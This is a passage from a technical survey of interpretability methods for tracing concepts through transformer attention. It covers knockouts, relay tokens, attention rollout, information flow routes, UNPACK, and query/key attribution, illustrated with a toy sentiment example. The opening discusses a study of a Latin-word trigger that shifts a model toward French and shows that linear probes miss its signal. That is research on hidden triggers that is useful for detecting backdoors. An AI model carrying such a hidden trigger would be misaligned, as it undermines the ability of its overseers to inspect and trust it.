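The role of layer 17 is uncertain. Restoring its attention output in a run with a corrupted trigger recovered 22% of the preference for French on average, but the standard deviation across prompts was 15 points. Zeroing the layer's attention output or knocking out its heads didn't suppress the trigger enough to establish its role. The layer 0 result is also ambiguous. Erasing a token's keys and values there hides it from every later position, including the rest of the trigger, so the pieces of each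 Latin word may have failed to combine.

Erasing a key also differs from masking because a zero key gives a raw match of 0, to which the softmax can still assign weight. Suppose the comma's match in head A was −2. Erasing its key and value would raise its weight from 0.10 to 0.45 and make its transformed value zero. The comma would become an artificial sink, so head A would add only 0.06 to the concept score, compared with 0.11 after masking. In models whose heads share keys and values, erasing them also affects every head in the group, while masking can target one.

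This study also shows that a concept score can miss a trigger's effect. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English. On prompts with the trigger, the probes classified the last position as English through most of the middle and late layers. Yet replacing the state at that position, at any single layer, with one from a run with a corrupted trigger removed the model's preference for French. The French score in those layers was already low, so a knockout measured only by that score would have shown almost no drop and wrongly suggested that the trigger didn't matter.

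They suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the direction for ordinary French. But the French direction was consistent across sentences only in layers 0 to 5, so the middle layers may have no single French direction to compare the signal with. If a knockout barely changes the concept score, that result should be interpreted only if the score was clearly above its baseline in the ordinary run.

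### Probe scores under knockout

Two studies from 2026 measure a probe's output instead of the model's, which is closer to tracing a concept. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict from a model's internal states whether its answer to a question was false. They tested 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. They blocked all later positions from attending to key question tokens, such as "South Carolina" and "capital" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" For a probe at a given layer, they blocked attention to these tokens in that layer and all earlier ones.

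The probe's output changed substantially for some answers and hardly at all for others. Luo and colleagues conclude that signals of truthfulness reach the probe either from the question or from the answer itself. This split is partly a result of their method, because they sorted the answers by whether the knockout changed the probe's prediction. Better evidence comes from running the model on the answers without any question. The probe's output again changed for the first group and stayed nearly the same for the second. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens also had little effect, so blocking some attention does not alone explain the result.

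Sorting by whether the prediction changed ranks a move from 0.51 to 0.49 above one from 0.99 to 0.60. The change in the score itself is more informative for tracing. Taken literally, the paper's formula sets attention weights to zero instead of masking the raw query-key matches, so a replication would need to specify which version it uses.

Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, used the method on a model that reads images as 576 patches. They trained a probe at every layer to predict what each patch shows, and looked at images in which the early layers confused, for example, a ceiling with the sky. They masked all patches that the model had classified as sky, so that no image patch in any layer could attend to them. The remaining errors disappeared in earlier layers than without the mask. Masking the ceiling patches instead left more errors in the later layers.

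The opposite results make a good control, since general damage from masking should have harmed the probe's predictions both times. However, the evidence is mostly visual comparisons on selected images. Wu and colleagues also point out that blocking attention at every layer can't show which layers are responsible.

Both studies block attention across whole layers, so they show which tokens the concept comes from but not which heads carry it. Tracing a concept through particular heads requires narrower knockouts, whose results are easier to misinterpret.

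### Choosing the window of layers

A window of layers that is too narrow can miss a real dependence. If the colon attends to the comma in layers 10, 11 and 12, blocking only layer 11 still lets information through in the other two. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found no significant change when they blocked attention to the words other than the subject in one layer at a time, although wider windows showed a clear effect.

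Blocking attention across too wide a window of layers can show the dependence without showing where it occurs. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), a study of models that process sound and video, compared windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers. Windows of one and three layers gave small, noisy falls because the remaining attention easily made up for the block. With 11 layers, the fall spread over so much of the model that it no longer showed where the transfer ended. The study chose seven layers, partly because nine would be almost a third of the 28 layers in its larger models.

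No window width is right for every model, so the best control is to repeat the knockout with several widths. Geva and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 21 layers. The same two stages appeared each time, apart from the single-layer exception, and wider windows produced larger falls. The size of a fall therefore means little without the window's width, and comparisons between sources should use the same width.

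Khan and colleagues give the most detailed example of finding a window. Their model, Laya, chooses between answer options, each written as a name followed by a description. It reads each option's score from a marker token placed before that option. Khan and colleagues moved the names to the wrong descriptions, and a fine-tuned Laya picked the option with the right name instead of the one with the right description in 66.9% of 320 questions.

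Blocking each marker's attention to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 lowered this rate to 16.2%. Blocking any single layer had a smaller effect, though layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41.2 percentage points. Khan and colleagues had predicted that the model would read the names in the first third of its layers, which is a good reason to test every layer instead of guessing. The model is an encoder, whose tokens can also attend to later ones, and the questions are synthetic, so these layer numbers shouldn't be expected to carry over to a chat model.

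### When later layers read the source again

If we block only the colon's attention in head A's layer, the comma's own state doesn't change, so any head in a later layer can still attend to the comma and read the same information.

Khan and colleagues observed this kind of rereading. They copied the markers' states from runs with the original names into runs with swapped names. Copying the states before layer 13 undid less than 5% of the swap's effect, because the markers then read the swapped names in the following layers. Copying them at layer 16 undid 90% of the effect on one half of the questions and 70% on the other half.

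To check for rereading, we can block attention to the source from head A's layer up to layer $L$ and compare the result with that of the narrow window. If the narrow window lowers the concept score by 0.05 and the longer block lowers it by 0.25, later layers were probably rereading the source and compensating for most of what the narrow window blocked.

Even the longer block removes only the target's direct attention to the source if the tokens in between can still attend to the source. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) warns of this for a model that answers questions about images. Blocking the final token from attending to the question measures what that direct attention adds to the information already in the tokens in between, not the question's total influence. The sentiment may therefore have begun at "dreadful" even if masking that word causes only a small fall in sentiment at the colon.

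### Compensation by other heads

Other heads can hide a dependence in two ways. They may already carry the same information, so losing one head matters little. They may also change what they do in response to the knockout, as in the earlier example, where a head contributed 0.5 to the right answer but removing it took away only 0.2.

Both kinds of compensation lead to the same small fall, but we can separate them by splitting the concept score in the altered run as well. Suppose masking the comma in head A lowers the colon's score from 0.60 to 0.431 a few layers later:

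| Term | Ordinary run | Comma masked in head A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.35 | 0.111 | −0.239 |
| Other heads | 0.15 | 0.24 | +0.09 |
| MLPs at the colon | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Embedding and biases | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.431 | −0.169 |

The other heads added 0.09 more than before, which made up for part of the loss. Only heads in later layers can do this, since the heads in head A's own layer read the same states as in the ordinary run. Looking at the terms one by one would show which heads changed and which tokens their added contributions came from. If no term had grown, the score remaining after the knockout would be what the other components were already adding.

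Another control fixes the outputs of all later heads and MLPs at the colon to their values from the ordinary run. The concept score then falls by the full 0.239. The gap between this fall and the actual one, 0.07, is the net response of the later layers.

Laya shows how widely a model can spread one task across its attention heads. When Khan and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its average, the rate at which the model followed the name changed by at most 8.8 points. Replacing the top 20 heads together lowered the rate from 75.0% to 65.0% on a set of 160 questions, while replacing 20 random heads lowered it to 72.5%. Blocking the markers' attention to the names in four layers lowered it to 19.4%. This is evidence that many heads carry the information, but it doesn't show that any of them changed its behaviour to compensate.

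The attention weights were little help in finding the heads that mattered. Across all 448 heads, the attention from a marker to its option's name had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the effect of removing the head. Across windows of four layers, the correlation was 0.73, but there were only 13 windows and they overlapped.

Blocking several routes at once can reveal a dependence that separate knockouts miss. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a model's answer depended on a letter in an image, and information about the letter could reach the final colon by more than one route. Stopping the tokens just before the colon from attending to the image left the answer intact in 96.4% of cases. Also blocking 32 attention heads at the colon from the image reduced this to 2.6%. The first result alone could have led someone to dismiss the route through the earlier tokens, even though it was able to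 carry the answer.

A competing source can also hide a model's dependence on another source. Khan and colleagues trained versions of Laya on texts with shuffled or meaningless option names, which taught them to rely on the descriptions. One of these models followed a misplaced name in only about 11% of questions. But when the markers were blocked from attending to the descriptions, such models again followed the name in 56 to 58% of questions. They still used the names, but the descriptions had normally outweighed them. A concept score can hide a dependence in the same way if one source raises the score and another lowers it.

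### States unlike any seen in training

A knockout can lower the concept score by disrupting the model in general. Later layers receive states that did not occur in training, and $d$ may no longer measure the concept properly in them. For example, masking an attention sink can make a head's output several times larger than usual.

The basic control is to block other tokens in the same heads and layers. Khan and colleagues blocked the markers from the question, from the other options and from the main text. They also blocked attention between names and descriptions. None of these controls changed how often the model followed the name by more than 5.9 points in any window, while blocking the names themselves changed it by about 50 points. In a language model, the control tokens should also have attention weights similar to those of the blocked source. The formula for masking divides by $1 -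 \alpha_j$, so blocking tokens with almost no weight would barely test for the effects of renormalisation.

It also helps to measure something the knockout shouldn't change. With the original names in place, Laya answered 90.3% of questions correctly before the main knockout and 90.0% after it. Replacing the 80 most influential heads lowered this accuracy to 41.9%, so the fall in name-following that came with it can't be evidence about names alone. For the film example, we could check that the colon still represents unrelated facts, such as the tense of the sentence. We could also block the same positions in a neutral text. If the sentiment score falls just as much there, the knockout isn't removing anything specific to "dreadful".

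The choice of intervention can strongly affect the model's output. In their patching experiments, Kulumba and colleagues first corrupted the trigger by replacing its token embeddings with random noise. In 6 of 10 test cases, the model then wrote repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense instead of English. They repeated the main experiments using the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of", which removed the trigger but kept the input ordinary.

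From layer 7 onwards, restoring the last position's state brought back the same share of the French preference under both methods, to within about three percentage points. At layer 3, it brought back 1% with noise and 47% with ordinary words, because the noise had left the heads in the next few layers with unusable inputs and they couldn't finish combining the trigger. A knockout at the colon can be checked the same way, by replacing "dreadful" with a neutral adjective, running the model without blocking anything, and seeing whether the concept score falls by a similar amount. The replacement also removes whatever relay tokens had collected from "dreadful", so it should be compared with a knockout that stops every later position from attending to the word.

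## Following the concept through intermediate tokens

The comma contributes 0.25 of the 0.35 that head A adds to the concept score, more than any other source token. But a comma expresses no sentiment on its own, so most of that sentiment must have come from another token. Finding the word that supplied it requires splitting the comma's state as well and tracing the concept back another step.

### A two-step calculation

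Suppose an earlier head, head B, attended from the comma to "dreadful" and wrote 2.0 of the comma's 2.5. Head A gives the comma a weight of 0.10, so 0.20 of the sentiment it read from the comma began at "dreadful". It also read 0.10 directly from "dreadful". The word therefore supplied 0.30 of head A's 0.35, and the rest of the comma's sentiment supplied 0.05.

Yet masking "dreadful" from the colon lowers head A's score by only 0.0375, as the last section's formula gives. The comma has already collected the sentiment, and it gains some of the freed attention weight. Blocking the comma from attending to "dreadful" has a much larger effect:

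| Blocked connection | Head A's score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0 |
| Colon to "dreadful" | 0.3125 | 0.0375 |
| Comma to "dreadful" | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.0625 | 0.2875 |

These numbers hold if head B moves nothing relevant from the tokens that gain its freed weight, and if the colon's match with the comma stays the same. In that case, blocking both connections removes almost the full 0.30. Someone who tested only the colon's attention would conclude that the comma matters and the word hardly does.

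### Relay tokens in real models

Tigges and colleagues found relays of this kind in Pythia-2.8b, using short stories in which two characters like or dislike parties. Each story ends with an invitation to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of the characters feels "excited" or "nervous". They replaced the value vectors at a phrase such as "John hates parties," with those from a version where the character feels the opposite way about parties, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right answer. They froze the attention weights because the model could otherwise have stopped attending to the changed commas.

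Changing the whole phrase lowered the preference by 75%. Changing only the words before the comma lowered it by 38%, and changing only the commas by 37%. So the commas held about as much usable sentiment as the words they followed.

The effect of punctuation grew relative to that of the phrases before it as the distance increased. Tigges and colleagues ended the phrases with periods and inserted irrelevant sentences after them, such as one about the colour of a character's hat. With no extra text, changing the periods had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. These results come from one story template, and the ratio could have risen because the periods gained influence or because the phrases lost it. Still, the results suggest that a single step back is more likely to end at a relay when the source is far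 away.

The character's repeated name and the word "feels" also act as relays in these stories. Some heads read mainly the comma and wrote to these tokens, which later heads then read. A route from "hates" to the answer can therefore contain at least three attention steps.

For ordinary film reviews, how much the commas matter depends on the measure. As described earlier, removing the sentiment direction only at the commas reduced accuracy nearly half as much as removing it everywhere. But it lowered the model's preference for the right label by only 18%, about a quarter of the 71% that Tigges and colleagues found when they removed the direction everywhere. The model may have had only a slight preference for the right label to begin with on many of the reviews it got wrong.

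Words made of several tokens also create relays. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens. They patched each head's output from a prompt with a repeated word into a prompt without the repetition. They checked whether this raised the probability of the word's second token one step before the model would have to write it. A head that raises this probability probably carries the whole word.

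These heads tended to attend to the last token of the word they were about to copy. In Llama-2-7b, a head that was about to copy "windowpane" attended to its final piece, "ane". Across that model's heads, copying whole words had a correlation of 0.44 with attention to the last token, measured with weighted lengths. Replacing the strongest heads' outputs with their averages made the model worse at translating and finding synonyms, but not at copying word for word. If a model split "dreadful" into "dread" and "ful", a head could take all the sentiment from "ful", and "dread" would look irrelevant.

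A relay can also be a token the model generated. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, a method that assigns credit to the generated tokens a later output depends on, then passes that credit back to those tokens' sources for a limited number of steps.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

The oldest methods for following routes use only attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the weights over all the heads in a layer to get a table $\bar W^{\ell}$, with one row per target and one column per source. Since a position also keeps its own state, they mix this table in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$:

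$$A^{\ell} = 0.5\,\bar W^{\ell} + 0.5\, I, \qquad \tilde A^{\ell} = A^{\ell}\,\tilde A^{\ell-1}.$$

The second formula is attention rollout. It multiplies the tables together, which multiplies the weights along each route and then adds these products over all routes between the same two tokens.

Attention flow treats the same tables as a network of pipes, where each weight is a pipe's capacity. It computes the largest flow that can pass between the target and an input token. A single route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so its value is the smallest weight along it instead of the product of the weights. Routes that share a pipe must share its capacity.

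To compare them on the toy example, suppose the model has two layers, with head B in the first and head A in the second. At the comma, head B gives a weight of 0.40 to "dreadful" and 0.60 to the start token. At every other position, it attends only to the start token.

| Token | Head A's attention weight | Rollout | Flow | Amount supplied to head A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.70 | 0.665 | 1.00 | 0 |
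| "dreadful" | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Comma | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Final colon | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

For "dreadful", rollout adds 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the direct route and 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 for the route through the comma. Both methods find the relay, but they have all the weaknesses of raw attention weights. For example, the start token still gets the highest score, although it contributes nothing.

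Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For each word, they measured how much the prediction changed when they replaced that word with an unknown token. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They found no similar improvement in a DistilBERT model trained on film reviews, where the last-layer correlations with gradients were all between 0.09 and 0.14.

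Both models were encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a decoder, such as GPT-2 or Llama, the mask lets more positions attend to early tokens than to later ones, so both methods are biased towards early tokens. They recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. When *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to a decoder for question answering, it reached an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. On images, rollout put most of its weight on the last two patches, possibly because of the mask. Attention flow required too much computation to run, since the amount grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

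Neither method takes into account what the heads moved. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) limits its claims to how attention weights would spread information, not how the model's states actually change. The result is also the same for every possible output, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers, so it would be the same for every concept direction. Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) met this limitation in practice in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*. They used attention flow to find out why translation models sometimes drop a "not", and found nothing that could help detect or fix the error.

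### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use the vectors that heads move instead of attention weights. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the states at each position after each layer's attention and after its MLP. The edges are the vectors added to form each state: the previous state, the MLP's output, and each head's weighted, transformed value from each source position.

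If a state $y$ is the sum of vectors $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the importance of one of them depends on how close it lies to the sum:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}.$$

The subscript 1 means that a vector's length is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If a vector is further from $y$ than the zero vector is, its importance is 0.

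The method then searches backwards:

1. Start with the last state at the position that makes the prediction.
2. Compute the importance of every vector that was added to form it.
3. Keep the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and drop the rest.
4. Repeat this for the states at the other end of the edges that remain, until the search reaches the input.

Tracing these routes takes one run of the model. Ferrando and Voita make the normalisation linear by treating its divisor as a constant. On tasks that researchers had already studied by patching, the routes contained most of the known attention heads.

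The weakness for tracing a concept is in the importance formula. Suppose states have only two entries, and the second lies along $d$. The colon's state starts at (9, 0). Head A adds (0.07, 0) from the start token, (0.79, 0.10) from "dreadful" and (0.17, 0.25) from the comma. These vectors match the lengths and contributions of the toy head. The new state is (10.03, 0.35). The existing state has an importance of 86.7%, "dreadful" 8.6%, the comma 4.0% and the start token 0.7%.

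A threshold of 0.05 would drop the comma, and the search would never reach the route that carried most of the sentiment. At 0.04, which Ferrando and Voita use for one of their graphs, the comma barely passes. Starting the search at the colon's state in layer $L$ doesn't help, because each importance still refers to the whole state, not its part along $d$.

The method is better suited to finding what a model does in general. In Llama 2, Ferrando and Voita found that heads attending to the previous token and heads merging the pieces of a word were important across many texts. The merging heads would help explain why the last token of a word so often serves as a relay.

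### Carrying the direction back

A route can stay with the concept if every step asks what the source added along $d$ at the target. At the comma, the direction that matters is the one that head A reads when it writes along $d$, which the section on source contributions introduced:

$$u_A = W_V^{A\top} W_O^{A\top} d .$$

Because $u_A$ needn't resemble $d$, it can be a mistake to look for the source of the comma's contribution along $d$ itself.

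The state at the comma is again a sum of everything that earlier components added there, so its dot product with $u_A$ splits in the same way as the concept score. In the example, the split might look like this:

| Added at the comma | Dot product with $u_A$ | After head A's weight of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Head B, from "dreadful" | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| MLPs at the comma | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| The comma's embedding | 0.1 | 0.01 |
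| Total | 2.5 | 0.25 |

Head B's term leads back to "dreadful" in the same way, with $u_A$ in place of $d$:

$$u_{BA} = \frac{1}{r}\, W_V^{B\top} W_O^{B\top} u_A .$$

Here $r$ is the divisor that normalised the comma's state before head A read it, held at its value from the run. The learned scale of the normalisation belongs in the matrices. The whole route from a source $j$ through a relay $m$ to the target $i$ then contributes

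$$\alpha^A_{im}\;\alpha^B_{mj}\;(x_j \cdot u_{BA}).$$

If the state at "dreadful" has a dot product of 5.0 with $u_{BA}$, the route contributes 0.10 × 0.40 × 5.0 = 0.20. *Observable Propagation* (2023) also multiplies by transposed matrices, through one head or several, but starts from a chosen measurement of the model's output instead of a concept direction.

We build a route from $d$ by starting with the table of source contributions at the target and picking the entries with the largest absolute values. For each one, we compute the direction that matters at its source, split the source's state along that direction into terms, and continue with the earlier heads whose terms are large. The terms at each step should add up to the number being split, so we can catch mistakes by checking the sum.

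The number of routes grows quickly with the number of heads in each route. In GPT-2 small, the twelve-token example has 1,728 combinations of one head and one source for the final colon, but 741,312 routes with two heads in different layers. Following only large terms keeps the search small but may miss a token that supplied the concept through many weak routes. If we need only the total for each input token, a single backward pass that treats attention weights and divisors as constants can sum over all the routes.

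Like the source contributions, these numbers depend on frozen attention. A route made only of these products also leaves out the effects of any MLPs along it.

### Recursive direct feature attribution

Kissane and colleagues trace routes with sparse autoencoders, which adds labels to the steps. Their method starts from a feature in an attention layer's output and splits its activation by source position, as described earlier. At a chosen source, it uses a second autoencoder to write the residual stream as a sum of features and calculates how much each one contributed to that activation. It then splits the activation of one of these features among the earlier components. If a large part came from an attention layer, the method writes that layer's output as features too and repeats the process from one of them.

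When tracing a concept direction $d$, the first step can use $d$ in place of a feature. Later steps follow the features that contributed to $d$, such as one for names or one for complaints, rather than $d$ itself. This makes a route easier to understand because each step comes with a description of what the model moved.

One of Kissane and colleagues' examples starts at "She" in "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She" and traces back to two features at "anda", the last token of "Amanda". One feature responds to names that end in "anda" and the other to "Amanda" itself. The source is again the final token of a word, and its features show that it represents the whole name.

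Their "Dave" example shows two limits of the method. The word "is" contributed 0.52 to the feature at the end of the text. When they divided this among the features at "is", the largest term was the autoencoder's error, at 0.13. This error is the part of the state that the features fail to reproduce, so it has no label. They then traced one of the features at "is" to its sources. The largest was an MLP, which the method can't trace through, so they continued through the second-largest, an attention layer with a feature for tokens that come after "Dave".

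So the evidence that "is" relays information about Dave covers only part of what "is" contributed. With each further step, more of the contribution would go untraced because of errors and MLPs.

### Why MLPs break the sum

The terms of a route add up because each step is linear once attention is frozen. A head's output for the sum of two vectors is then the sum of its outputs for each. This may not hold for an MLP, because it applies a nonlinear function to every neuron.

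Take a neuron at the comma that adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. Head B brings it 0.6 from "dreadful", and another head brings 0.6 from "film". The neuron's output is 0.2, and neither input alone would have activated it. There are several ways to divide that output:

| Rule | "dreadful" | "film" | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass each input through alone | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
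| Remove each input in turn | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Hold the neuron switched on | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Divide in proportion to the inputs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

No rule is correct in general, because the output depends on the combination. The last rule leaves no remainder only because it forces the shares to add up. The second rule measures the effect of removal, which also depends on the model's real neuron and an arbitrary way of splitting it.

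The methods in this section handle MLPs differently. Rollout and flow ignore them. Information flow routes treat an MLP as a single edge and continue from the whole state it read, regardless of which part its neurons used. Recursive direct feature attribution stops when it reaches an MLP. The split that Popovič and Färber use holds the gates at their values from the run, which resembles keeping the neuron switched on. Palit and colleagues, whose toxicity experiment came up earlier, avoid tracing through MLPs by replacing them with a network of sparse features, but they then trace the replacement, which is not quite the original model.

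When the MLP terms are small, stopping is the most cautious choice. In the toy example, the comma's MLPs account for 0.04 of head A's score. Even if they computed all of that from what head B brought, "dreadful" would supply 0.34 instead of 0.30, and the answer would be the same. If the MLPs supplied most of the comma's sentiment, a route that stopped there would explain very little. In that case, a better check is to block the comma from attending to "dreadful" and measure how far the MLP terms at the comma fall.

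### UNPACK

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) introduces UNPACK, which continues the trace through MLPs. It relies on a similarity between attention heads and MLPs. A head selects source positions by their attention weights and adds up their vectors. An MLP selects neurons by their activations and adds up their output vectors. If we hold the attention weights and activations at their values from the run, both components become weighted sums, and the same rule can divide credit in both.

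Each component at the target starts with a credit equal to its direct contribution to the output. The method then alternates between two stages:

1. It divides a component's credit among the source positions or neurons it selected. Each one's share depends on how much it added along a given direction. At the target, this is the direction for the predicted word. In earlier layers, it is the direction of the output that the component actually wrote.
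2. It divides each of those shares among the earlier components that produced it. For a neuron, the shares follow the contributions to its input, as in the last row of the table above. For a head, a third of the credit goes to what built the value vector, and the other two thirds go to what built the query and the key, which determine where the head attended.

The process repeats until all the credit reaches the embeddings, which gives each input token a positive or negative score. Tracing $d$ only requires replacing the predicted word's direction with $d$ at the start. For head A, the first stage then gives exactly the source contributions of 0, 0.10 and 0.25.

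Dividing credit in proportion to signed contributions produces very large shares when the contributions nearly cancel. If two sources contribute 1.1 and −1.0, the sum is 0.1, and their shares would be 11 and −10 times the credit being divided. UNPACK prevents this by never dividing by less than 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values. The shares become 0.65 and −0.60, which add up to only about 0.06, so most of the credit is lost. The token scores therefore no longer have to add up to the number the search began with, but without the limit they did no better than chance in a small test.

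### Results on the indirect-object task

Chen and colleagues tested the routes on the indirect-object task, in which a model continues sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". The right answer is "Alice", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues had already mapped the mechanism for this task in detail in 2023, using patching to identify 26 heads in GPT-2 small that carry it out.

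The second "Bob" works as a relay. There, some heads detect that the name is repeated by attending to its earlier occurrence or to the token that followed that occurrence. Later heads, called S-Inhibition heads, move this information from the second "Bob" to the end of the sentence. This makes the heads that copy a name to the output less likely to attend to "Bob", so they copy "Alice". The route therefore carries information about repetition and position, not the name itself.

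To see whether UNPACK finds this relay, Chen and colleagues started it from each of four S-Inhibition heads in 100 prompts and ranked the earlier heads that contributed to the values there. Heads that detect duplicates appeared in 95% of the searches, with a median rank of 1. Induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, appeared in 96%, with a median rank of 2. The known connections through queries and keys also ranked near the top. One route ran from the embedding of the second name through the first MLP at that position, then through an S-Inhibition head to the end of the sentence. The method therefore carries credit through an MLP where recursive direct feature attribution would stop.

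The ranking left out the heads in the first layer, and including them made some ranks worse. Components in that layer received much credit on every prompt, whether or not it repeated a name. Chen and colleagues noticed this by comparing the prompts with matched ones that used three different names. Up to the middle layers, heads from the known mechanism appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the matched prompts, while other heads dropped by at most 19 points. The first layer hardly changed. A component can therefore rank high on one prompt merely because it contributes regardless of the prompt, and comparison with a contrasting prompt can reveal this.

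Chen and colleagues also compared the token scores with the results of AttnLRP, CP-LRP and information flow routes. AttnLRP and CP-LRP both pass a score backwards through the layers by fixed rules, and CP-LRP treats attention weights as constants.

The first test removed input tokens from 300 sentences, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked, and tracked the predicted word's probability. A good ranking should produce a large gap between the two probability curves. The second test measured how strongly a name supports predicting itself. A name that occurs once should do this by copying, but the second "Bob" should do it much less because the model suppresses repeated names. The percentages are shares of all positive credit in the prompt.

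| Method | Gap between removal orders | A single name, for itself | The same name, for another name | A repeated name, for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 23.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Information flow routes | 0.084 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 54.5% | −4.3% | 2.1% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 73.9% | 2.5% | 26.2% |

UNPACK and information flow routes are nearly tied on the removal test. But information flow routes gave a name exactly the same score whether the predicted word was that name or another. Chen and colleagues note that this is by design, since the method's token scores can't be negative and don't depend on the word being predicted. The tie suggests that a method can do well on a removal test by finding tokens that matter in general, so a high score isn't good evidence that it can tell which tokens supplied a particular concept.

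In the other columns, all the methods show less support from a repeated name than from a single one. Chen and colleagues don't claim that UNPACK does better than the other methods here, because the correct scores are unknown. They found the same difference between the first and second occurrence of a name in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In three of the five, the second occurrence counted against its own name.

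### Keeping the sign and the concept

UNPACK starts from a chosen direction but doesn't follow it throughout. After the first step, it divides each component's credit among earlier components according to what they contributed to its whole output, not just along the direction that matters for $d$. At "dreadful", the transformed value has length 4.0, of which only 0.5 lies along $d$. Earlier components could receive credit for building the rest of that vector, even if they added no sentiment.

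| Method | Keeps signs | Keeps the concept | Treatment of MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout and flow | No | No | Ignores them |
| Information flow routes | No | No | One undivided edge |
| Carrying $d$ back | Yes | Yes | Stops |
| Recursive direct feature attribution | Yes | Replaces it with features | Stops |
| UNPACK | Yes | At the first step | Divides by neuron |

For a question about one concept, it seems best to carry $d$ back through the value and output matrices and list the MLP terms separately. If those terms are large, the route can be continued with UNPACK's rule for neurons, using the direction carried back to the MLP to weight each neuron. This calculation should leave out UNPACK's query and key branches, because they explain the attention weights, which are held fixed when attention is frozen.

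A narrow knockout can also test a route. In the toy example, blocking the comma from attending to "dreadful" in head B should lower head A's score by about 0.20. A much smaller drop would mean that another head brought the same sentiment to the comma, that head B found it at another token once "dreadful" was hidden, or that head A shifted its attention. Splitting the comma's state along $u_A$ again in the altered run can distinguish the first two explanations from the third.

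## Why a head looked at a token: the query and key side

The calculations so far treat the attention weights as frozen. They show that the comma contributes 0.10 × 2.5 to the concept score through head A, but not why its weight was 0.10 rather than 0.01. They also assign no contribution to a token that influenced only the weights, even if the concept score would fall sharply without it.

### Content and steering

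A token can supply content, the information that a head moves to the target along $d$. It can also steer the head by changing how the head divides its attention.

In the film example, "mood" could plausibly steer without supplying any sentiment. Suppose an earlier head, head C, copies to the colon the information that the text is about to name a mood. Head A builds its query from the colon's state, and the copied information raises its raw match with "dreadful" and with the comma by 2.0 each. Head A gives "mood" itself no weight, so the source contribution of "mood" is 0. If the text ended in "Her name:" instead, head A would lose the extra 2.0 at both positions:

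| Source position | Raw match with "mood" | Weight | Contribution | Raw match with "name" | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 2.95 | 0.70 | 0 | 2.95 | 0.945 | 0 |
| "dreadful" | 1.69 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.31 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Comma | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.35 | | 1 | 0.064 |

Head A's score falls by more than four fifths. The transformed values are the same in both texts, because "dreadful" and the comma come before the word that changed. Blocking the colon from attending to "mood" in head A would also miss the dependence, because the attention weight there is already zero. Blocking the same attention in head C would reveal the dependence.

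"Mood" affects where the head attends through the query. A token can also act through the key, by changing the state at the attended position, and the start token affects attention by competing for weight. In the indirect-object task, the second "Bob" makes the final heads attend less to that name. The same token can supply content and affect attention. If head B's output at the comma also made the comma a better match for head A's query, "dreadful" supplied the sentiment and increased head A's attention to the comma.

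### Splitting the raw match into pairs

The raw match, which most papers call the attention score, is a product of the two states. If we combine the query and key matrices into one, its formula becomes

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top M x_j, \qquad M = \frac{W_Q^\top W_K}{\sqrt{k}} .$$

This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either state while the other stays fixed. If we freeze the normalisation divisors, each state is a sum of what earlier components wrote there. Writing $x_i = \sum_a p_a$ for the target and $x_j = \sum_b r_b$ for the source, we get

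$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b p_a^\top M r_b .$$

Each term pairs something written at the target with something written at the source. The match of 1.0 between the colon and the comma might split like this:

| Written at the colon | From "dreadful", through head B | Everything else at the comma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "mood", through head C | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Everything else at the colon | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
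| Total | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.0 |

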